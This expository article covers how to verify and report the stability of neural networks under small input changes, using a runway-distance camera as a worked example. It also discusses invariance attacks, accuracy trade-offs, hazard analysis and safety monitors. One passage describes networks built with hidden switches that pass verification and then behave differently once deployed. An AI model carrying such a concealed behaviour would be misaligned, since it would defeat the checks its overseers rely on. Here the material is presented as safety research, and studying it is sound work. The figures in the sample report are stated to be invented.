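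In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), a network still classified 92% of handwritten digits correctly after a 40-step search for small changes that would cause errors. A verifier then found more such changes and showed that the true figure was at most 82%. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), later analysis has shown that more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples are ineffective.

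### Undecided cases

Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 points, proves 820 stable and 50 unstable, and runs out of time on the other 130. The stable share is 82% (820/1,000) if all the undecided points are unstable and 95% (950/1,000) if they are all stable, so the report should give this range.

Dropping the undecided points gives 820/870, or 94%. This assumes that the undecided points are stable as often as the others, which is doubtful because points close to the limit tend to be the hardest to verify.

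The range of 82% to 95% applies to these 1,000 points. If they are an independent random sample, the range for similar pictures is wider, about 80% to 96%, because of sampling error. More points would reduce the sampling error, but only more computing time or a better verifier can settle the undecided cases.

Elboher and colleagues started with 1,342 test pictures and verified only the 1,145 that the network had classified correctly. Their published shares for noise and brightness cover the 1,097 whose analysis finished in time. Even if all 1,097 had been stable, they would have made up only 82% of the original pictures. Readers can calculate this because the paper gives all three numbers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also excludes cases that ran out of time, but it reports the timeout rates, which range from 1% to 5% in its main results. With 5% excluded, a published share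 of 90% would mean that the true share was between 85.5% and 90.5%.

A report is more useful if it explains why the verifier failed. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) notes that analysis usually ends with a count of the timeouts. The paper traces the difficulty of the 16 hardest problems in one test set to extremely loose interval bounds, which suggests trying a different method of calculating bounds before buying more computing time. It also uses problems with known answers to expose a bug that had made a popular verifier "prove" false claims, so a report should include the verifier's results on such problems.

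If a system can withhold its answer, the report should also give the share of inputs it rejected, alongside its accuracy on those it accepted. Valentin and colleagues' system, for example, rejects predictions that don't fit the known shape of the runway. Its accuracy on accepted pictures could improve simply because it rejected more of the difficult ones.

### The version, the hardware and the arithmetic

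A proof about a network needs a description of the computer to which it applies because, with rounding, a proof for the network on a workstation may not hold for the version on board. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the precision of the arithmetic or the order of operations. These networks could pass verification and then behave quite differently once deployed, and they defeated every verifier tested. The switches were added deliberately, so the result doesn't show that the behaviour of ordinary networks changes this much.

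The report should list the processor, number format and software versions for both the tests and the product, even if it supplies the network's file. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, lacks the implementation details needed to verify the deployed software.

### A sample report for the runway camera

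All the figures in this sample are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Changing any or all pixel values by up to 2 brightness levels moves the distance estimate by at most 20 m |
| Result | False for at least 5% of test pictures, proved for 82%, undecided for 13% |
| Reason for 2 levels | In measurements of five cameras, noise kept 99.9% of pixel values within 2 levels |
| Test points | One picture from a random moment in each of 1,000 approaches, at eight airports not used in training |
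| 300 m to 1 km | 260 pictures: 250 proved, 2 refuted, 8 undecided (96–99% stable) |
| 1 to 2 km | 370 pictures: 330 proved, 8 refuted, 32 undecided (89–98% stable) |
| 2 to 3 km | 370 pictures: 240 proved, 40 refuted, 90 undecided (65–89% stable) |
| Stable share in similar approaches | About 80–96%, including sampling error at 95% confidence |
| Random trials | Full measured noise, one trial per picture: 1 failure in 1,000 (rate below 0.5% at 95% confidence), average change 3 m |
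| Worst-case search | Projected gradient descent in both directions, 100 steps, 20 starts: found 47 of the 50 refuted cases, largest change 64 m at 2.8 km |
| Verifier | Branch and bound, 300 s per picture; all 130 undecided cases reached the time limit; 40 of 40 known answers correct |
| Seeds | 20 networks, 100 pictures each: proved share 61% (lowest), 79% (median), 88% (highest), 82% (released network, chosen before the comparison) |
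| Versions | Proofs: network 3.2, 32-bit, with a limit of 19 m. On board: network 3.2, 16-bit. Largest difference between their estimates: 0.4 m on the test pictures |
| Not tested | Snow, retraining without individual flights, flight with the autopilot |
| Files | Results for every picture, all counterexamples, test programs and settings |

The result comes directly after the claim and shows that the claim is false as written. A summary of only the random trials would have reported one failure in 1,000.

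The entry on noise shows that the proofs leave out noise above 2 levels, which nearly every real picture will contain. In a picture with a million pixels and three colour values per pixel, 0.1% of the values is 3,000. The random trials include this larger noise.

The verifier proved 82% of all pictures stable, but the rows for distance show a weak region beyond 2 kilometres. There it proved only 65% stable, and 40 of the 50 known failures occurred in that region. Dropping the undecided pictures would have raised the 65% to 86%.

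The search missed at least three harmful perturbations, which the verifier then found, so it may have missed others among the undecided pictures. The released network is close to the median of the 20 seeds. If the developers had presented the best of them, its 88% would have been a poor guide to the result of another training run.

The verifier used a limit of 19 metres to leave room for differences between the two versions. If conversion shifts each estimate by up to 0.4 metres, the change between two estimates can grow by up to 0.8 metres, which is within the 1-metre allowance. But the developers measured the 0.4-metre maximum on 1,000 pictures and did not prove it for every permitted change, so an assessor could reasonably ask for more evidence.

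### What published papers leave out

The reviews closest to this subject suggest that researchers describe their models better than the reliability of their results. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) covers 231 experimental papers on defences that use one kind of generative network. Most of the papers gave the model's configuration and performance measures, but evidence on random variation, reproducibility and performance in operation was much weaker. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that use tabular data, 32 of the 61 datasets appeared in only one study, which makes results hard to compare.

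More detailed audits come from neighbouring fields. In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 for nine kinds of problem. They found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. The total counts paywalls, which affected about half the sample but don't make a result less reliable. Other problems matter more here. Only 32 of the 83 papers with repeated experiments gave any measure of spread, and only 19 of the 101 linked to their code. Of the 67 papers with any links, 24 had at least one that was broken.

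Christodoulou and colleagues found that more than 80% of the medical imaging papers they reviewed claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones, but only 13% of classification papers and 10% of segmentation papers (on outlining structures in images) tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

Reporting can improve, as it has in graph machine learning. The share of papers there that report standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed at that level since, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026). This count is generous, because it includes papers that give standard deviations for just over 30% of their results. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist during that period, but we can't tell from these figures whether checklists caused the rise.

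### Do fixed templates help?

A long template may encourage developers to fill every box without thinking about which entries matter. It can also falsely reassure an assessor, since a completed box may contain a poor answer. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) offers a much shorter minimum: the number of runs, the seeds, the hardware, the tuning procedure, the comparisons mentioned in the text, and the code. This list is easier to follow, but a stability report could meet it without defining the perturbations or mentioning undecided cases.

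The completed checklist in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) shows that a checklist's usefulness depends on how fully its questions are answered. When asked whether the paper gives all its experimental settings, the researchers answer yes and refer to an appendix. For the question on error bars, they explain what varies between runs and disclose that their nominal 95% intervals had only 90.0% coverage in simulations with 50 seeds. That detail helps readers judge how far to trust the intervals, which a bare "yes" would not.

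The main argument for a template is that it makes omissions visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires an answer wherever it asks developers to "state whether" they met a condition, even if the answer is that they did not. The same rule would force the camera's developers to disclose that they had not tested it in snow.

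Automatic records also leave less room for box-ticking. The software in *RobustSeiz* (2026), which tests programs that detect epileptic seizures, adds a row to a results file after every experiment. The researchers ask authors to submit this file, including every experiment in their paper, without editing the results by hand. They describe the accompanying checklist as an aid, not a substitute for releasing code and data.

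For stability tests, a short core of required entries seems better than a long form or letting developers choose everything they report. The sample report has fifteen entries and fits on about a page. Most entries require a number or a reason instead of a "yes". Developers can still fill it in carelessly, but an assessor can check the entries against the files.

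## Do good results make a technique suitable for the task?

A system can be perfectly stable and useless, like the camera that reports 1,500 metres for every picture. A more realistic network could be just as stable and still place every runway 200 metres too far away because its training labels contained the same error.

Sometimes a small change in the input should change the answer. Suppose a second network on the same aircraft decides whether the runway is clear. From 3 kilometres away, a truck on the runway might cover only 20 pixels. A specification that the answer must stay the same whenever any 20 pixels change would require the network to give the same answer with or without the truck.

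### Networks that ignore too much

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can happen to networks that count as robust. They looked for small changes to a handwritten digit that make people see a different digit but don't change the network's answer. Their program took a picture of a test digit, found the most similar training picture of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test picture towards it as far as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

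A proof showed that one of the networks would keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits even if any or all of the pixels changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program made 100 altered digits within that limit, and people saw a new digit in 37 of them. The network kept the original label for 96 of the 100 and agreed with people on only 63. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label for pictures that now showed a different digit. On the digits edited by hand, the network agreed with people 12% of the time, about what guessing among ten digits would give.

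When changes to a few pixels altered people's answers, an undefended network gave the new answer 80% of the time, while five networks designed or trained for robustness gave it 27–58% of the time. Training against larger perturbations made networks miss such changes more often. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended ones.

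A limit of 0.4 is about 50 times the two brightness levels in the runway camera's claim. Tramèr and colleagues used handwritten digits because no other picture-recognition task had networks that withstood such large changes. Their result is therefore a warning about limits that are too large. It doesn't show that a network certified for two brightness levels overlooks trucks, although the researchers found some extra vulnerability even in networks trained with limits below 0.1.

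An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the fault, because it rarely contains the in-between pictures. The standard digits are centred and cleaned up, so a network can use crude clues, such as the number of bright pixels, that fail on messier handwriting. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training set brought the networks closer to people's judgement, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), training on both kinds of altered picture at once gives relatively high robustness to both, and works better than training on one kind after the other.

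A measure of change that always agreed with human judgement would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as solving the original task. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one. Engineers with a specific disturbance in mind can more simply show people the most heavily altered pictures the specification permits and ask whether the right answer is still the same.

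### Does robustness cost accuracy?

For some kinds of data, a classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust. Suppose it can use one strong clue that is right 90% of the time, or 10,000 weak ones. Each weak clue averages +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But a perturbation that shifts every weak clue by 0.06 toward the wrong class reverses the average, making the classifier nearly always wrong. If the same perturbation hardly affects the strong clue, a robust classifier has to use that clue and accept 90% accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, presents a theorem of this kind.

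Real pictures may not be like this. If pictures of different classes always differ by more than twice the permitted perturbation, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though training may not find it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several rival explanations of the trade-off, and notes that extra unlabelled data has let networks reach better combinations of accuracy and robustness.

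Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, attribute part of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the method of adversarial training, in which developers train a network on pictures that a search program has altered to cause errors. They found that for pictures already close to a boundary between classes, the strength of the alteration hardly affected the network's final robustness but did affect its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Altering those pictures less therefore recovered some accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

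The gain was small. On CIFAR-10, their best version of one network design labelled 82.8% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 51.7% when a standard set of attacks could change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 82.3% and 50.8%. Another method reached 85.5% on ordinary pictures but only 37.2% under attack. Networks without such training exceed 95% on ordinary pictures, so the trade-off remains large in practice, even if it is not inevitable in principle. A developer who wants robustness should expect to lose some accuracy and measure how much, using perturbations no larger than the task requires.

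### From a test result to a hazard

An unstable estimate causes harm only if the disturbance occurs in flight, the estimate moves far enough to matter, the autopilot follows it, and neither the crew nor another instrument detects the error. Most stability tests cover only whether the estimate moves that far.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a requirement for a single picture from the hazard. Its example is a camera that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns a crew that may have overlooked one. Safety assessors consider a faulty warning a minor hazard and tolerate one in 1,000 flight hours. They divide this allowance among the possible causes, so the sign detector may miss a sign in at most two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

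The system takes 12 pictures and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses it in 10% of pictures, independently each time, the chance of failure is

Σ (from *i* = 7 to 12) C(12, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.00005,

or one in 20,000, which is four times better than required. The highest tolerable miss rate is 12.4%. A network that most engineers would consider poor could thus be good enough for this job.

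The calculation depends heavily on the pictures being independent, and successive pictures of one sign are not. Suppose that in 1% of encounters the sun shines into the lens and the network misses the sign in all 12 pictures, and that it misses 9.1% of pictures in the other encounters. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the system now fails in at least one encounter in 100, which is 50 times as often as the target allows.

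Pai acknowledges the problem but replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which developers must check on real sequences of pictures. Such a check would expose the effect of the sun if developers test the requirement for whole sequences as well as the one for single pictures. That test for whole sequences takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure.

Pai also proposes a way to include robustness. He defines a model's failure probability as

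Σ (over all inputs *x*) *w*(*x*) × *P*(*x*),

where *w*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and *P*(*x*) is how often the input occurs. Researchers usually report robustness separately from performance on ordinary unseen data. Pai would treat both kinds of failure as parts of this one sum, so that a failure in unusual conditions counts in proportion to how often those conditions arise.

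Suppose the sun is low in 2% of the runway camera's approaches, and the network makes an error of 300 metres or more in 0.95% of those approaches and in 0.001% of the others. In a million approaches, that is 190 failures in low sun and about 10 in other light, or one failure in 5,000 approaches overall. A test set with no low sun would give 10 failures per million, and one that was half low sun would give about 4,800. Neither figure can be compared with a safety target until the results are weighted by how often each condition occurs.

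Pai leaves robustness and false alarms out of the sum for now, and he considers the present requirements too optimistic because they omit false alarms. The method covers only yes-or-no detections and would have to be extended to handle estimates such as a distance. The failure probability also changes if drift changes how often each input occurs. The sum is poorly suited to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can make a very rare input common.

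### A study in which the checks disagreed

In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) compared several checks on programs that read brain signals, which could one day control a wheelchair or a prosthetic hand. The data were scalp recordings of nine people imagining one of four movements. Bindra trained a small neural network, EEGNet, on one session from each person and tested it on another. He then searched for harmful changes with projected gradient descent, using 40 steps and two starts, and separately added disturbances that resemble faulty electrodes or electrical noise.

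| Check on EEGNet | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 59.4% (guessing gives 25%) |
| Output moves no further than the Lipschitz bound allows | Passed for all nine people at every perturbation size |
| Bound small enough to prove that the decision stays the same | 0% of cases at every size above zero |
| Search for harmful changes of size 0.25 | Accuracy falls by 25.7 percentage points |
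| Search for harmful changes of size 0.5 | Accuracy falls by 42.3 points |
| Strongest noise in a fast brain-wave band | Accuracy falls by 31.9 points |
| Strongest loss of electrode channels | Accuracy falls by 28.7 points |
| Largest shift in time | Accuracy falls by 1.7 points |

Bindra's main finding, that a certificate passed while the task failed, is true of the first check on the output. But this check could hardly have failed, because the Lipschitz constant limits the movement by definition. With a constant of 1,000, a change of 0.25 could move a score by 250, and the check would pass even if a movement of 2 was enough to change the decision. The stricter check, which compares the possible movement with the margin, never certified a decision, so it gave no false assurance. Bindra acknowledges that his bound is loose and that a tighter one might certify some decisions.

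He also describes the gap as independent of the network's design, because two classical decoders lost 33.5 and 24.4 points under the same kind of search. The simpler one, which applies a spatial filter and then a linear classifier, lost more. But he didn't certify either decoder, so their losses show only that classical methods can be fragile too.

The disturbance tests come closer to the hazard, although Bindra applied them after the signal had been cleaned and scaled, whereas a real fault would occur before those steps. As with reworded prompts, much of the instability did not show up in average accuracy. Mild random noise lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points but changed 16% of the answers, and a person steering a wheelchair would notice every change. Even without any disturbance, EEGNet was wrong about four times in ten, so no stability result could make it suitable for steering.

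### The main techniques compared

The table gives the main reason to expect stability or instability from each family of techniques.

| Technique | Input stability | Training stability | Dynamic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and rules | The answer jumps at thresholds, but engineers can list every jump | Nothing to retrain if people write the entries, though two experts may write different ones | An input near a threshold can switch the answer back and forth, and old entries stay until somebody edits them |
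| Linear models | The weights set the same slope everywhere, so the worst case is easy to calculate | A penalty on large weights limits the effect of one example, but the choice of inputs may still be arbitrary | Classical control theory applies if the machine is nearly linear too |
| Trees and averages of trees | One tree jumps at its thresholds, and averaging many makes each jump smaller | One changed label can alter the first test and everything below it, which averaging partly evens out | Answers stay within the range seen in training, so they can't follow conditions beyond it |
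| Neural networks | The output changes continuously, but may be steep in places that nobody has found | Different seeds give networks with equal scores that disagree on unusual cases | The strength of the response varies from state to state, so a proof has to cover the whole range |
| Learned controllers | A sensor error changes the action, but feedback may correct it at the next step | An early chance difference can change the data that the controller collects afterwards | Training can include the effects of its own errors, usually in a simulator that differs from the real machine |
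| Planners | A tiny change in costs can make a very different plan the best one | A hand-written planner has no training, but any learned cost estimate brings its own instability | Replanning follows new conditions, but can change too much or finish too late |
| Language models | Rewording can change the answer, and no formula describes all texts with the same meaning | Users can rarely retrain one, and a provider's update may change its behaviour | Each output becomes part of the next input, so an early difference can spread |

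Differences within a row can be larger than those between rows. For example, the input stability of a neural network with a built-in limit on its slope is closer to that of a linear model than to that of an unrestricted network. No row is best in every column. Hand-written rules avoid the problem of retraining, but somebody has to notice when they are out of date. The table is most useful for deciding which tests to run first.

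### Choosing an estimator for the runway camera

Suppose the developers have two candidates. The network has a typical error of 15 metres and usually stays within 40, but in one approach in 5,000 its estimate jumps by 300 metres or more. The other candidate is a formula that uses the runway's apparent width and its true width, taken from an airport database, to calculate the distance. The formula does not account for runway slope or aircraft tilt, so its typical error is 40 metres, but the developers have proved that the error is at most 80 metres for every slope and tilt in the operational design domain (ODD).

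If an autopilot follows the estimate, an error above 100 metres puts the aircraft more than 5 metres off its path. The safety assessment allows this in one approach in a million. The network makes such errors 200 times as often, so the formula is the better choice despite its larger typical error. If the estimate only appears on a screen beside other instruments, the assessment might allow one large error in 1,000 approaches. Both would then qualify, and the network would be the better choice because its typical error is smaller.

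An independent monitor could also make the network suitable. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second covers 7 metres between pictures, so an estimate that drops by 300 metres from one picture to the next must be wrong. A simple program can compare each change in the estimate with the speed measured by the aircraft's motion sensors, reject impossible jumps and hand over to the crew. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues call this kind of monitor a safety bag, and cite a railway signalling system that used one at the highest safety level. The monitor can't detect an error already present in the first picture. If it catches 95% of the large errors, 10 remain per million approaches.

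Narrowing the ODD to exclude low sun also leaves 10 per million, since 190 of the network's 200 large errors occur in low sun. The effect of combining this with the monitor depends on which errors the monitor misses. If it misses one error in 20 in any light, only 0.5 per million remain and the network meets the target. But the monitor may catch every sudden jump caused by glare and miss every error caused by an unusual runway. Excluding low sun then removes only errors that the monitor would have caught, and all 10 remain.

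The formula has a similar weakness, because its 80-metre limit assumes that the database is right. If a runway is 60 metres wide but the database lists it as 45, the formula will give a distance of 1,500 metres when the true distance is 2,000. If this happens in one approach in 100,000, it adds 10 dangerous approaches per million, and the formula also fails.

The two candidates can check each other. The system could use the network's estimate but withhold it whenever the two differ by more than 120 metres, the largest gap their usual errors can produce. A jump of 300 metres leaves them at least 220 metres apart, so the system would withhold the estimate. A wrong width in the database can't corrupt the network's estimate. If the causes of their errors are unrelated, both go wrong together in only one approach in 500 million.

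But they still share a camera. If a mechanic fits a lens that makes everything look 20% smaller, both will estimate 2,500 metres when the true distance is 2,000, and the cross-check will pass because they agree. The motion sensors offer a better check because they don't depend on the lens. While they measure 1,000 metres of flight, the camera estimate will fall by 1,250. The National Academies committee also mentions adding radar and lidar (a laser sensor) to cameras as a way to reach a risk target. Two networks trained on the same pictures would be a much weaker pair, because both may have learned the same misleading pattern.

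Handing over to the crew also carries risk. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues warn that excessive false alarms can create new hazards and that people have limited attention and reaction time. If the system withholds a good estimate in one approach in 500, and one in 1,000 of those handovers becomes dangerous, these handovers alone would add two dangerous approaches per million, twice the allowance. The developers may have to loosen the cross-check or make the handover earlier, when the crew has more time.

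### Can a technique be judged apart from its system?

Many safety engineers would say that you can't judge whether a technique is suitable without knowing the rest of the system. The National Academies report treats checking whether the combined parts are safe as a major part of verification. The classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469 support this view. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues explain that a technique in the class without adequate safety methods moves to a better class if designers add a sufficient safeguard, such as a monitor called a safety bag. The technique stays the same, but the monitor becomes the safety function, so the AI component no longer has to meet the safety standard.

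However, engineers have to choose a technique before the system exists, and some differences between techniques, such as whether anyone can list every jump in the output, don't depend on the system. Techniques also have limits that no amount of testing removes. The National Academies committee considers the gap between the error rates of image recognition and the targets for the most critical systems essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. This implies that a plan to use a network in the most critical role without any safeguard will fail, whatever the other components are.

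The two views conflict less than they seem to. The first best explains why good results can't show that a technique is suitable, while the second is most useful for ruling techniques out. Where they do conflict, much depends on whether an answer is easier to check than to produce. An estimate of runway distance is easier to check, because a monitor can use speed and time to detect an impossible value. A monitor that had to decide whether a shape on the road was a pedestrian would have to solve the same problem as the network it was checking. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues observe that it is hard to write down all the rules a monitor would need in open environments, although rules for a limited safe region may be possible. Where nobody can build a workable monitor and there is no simple fallback, the technique's own weaknesses count almost fully against using it.
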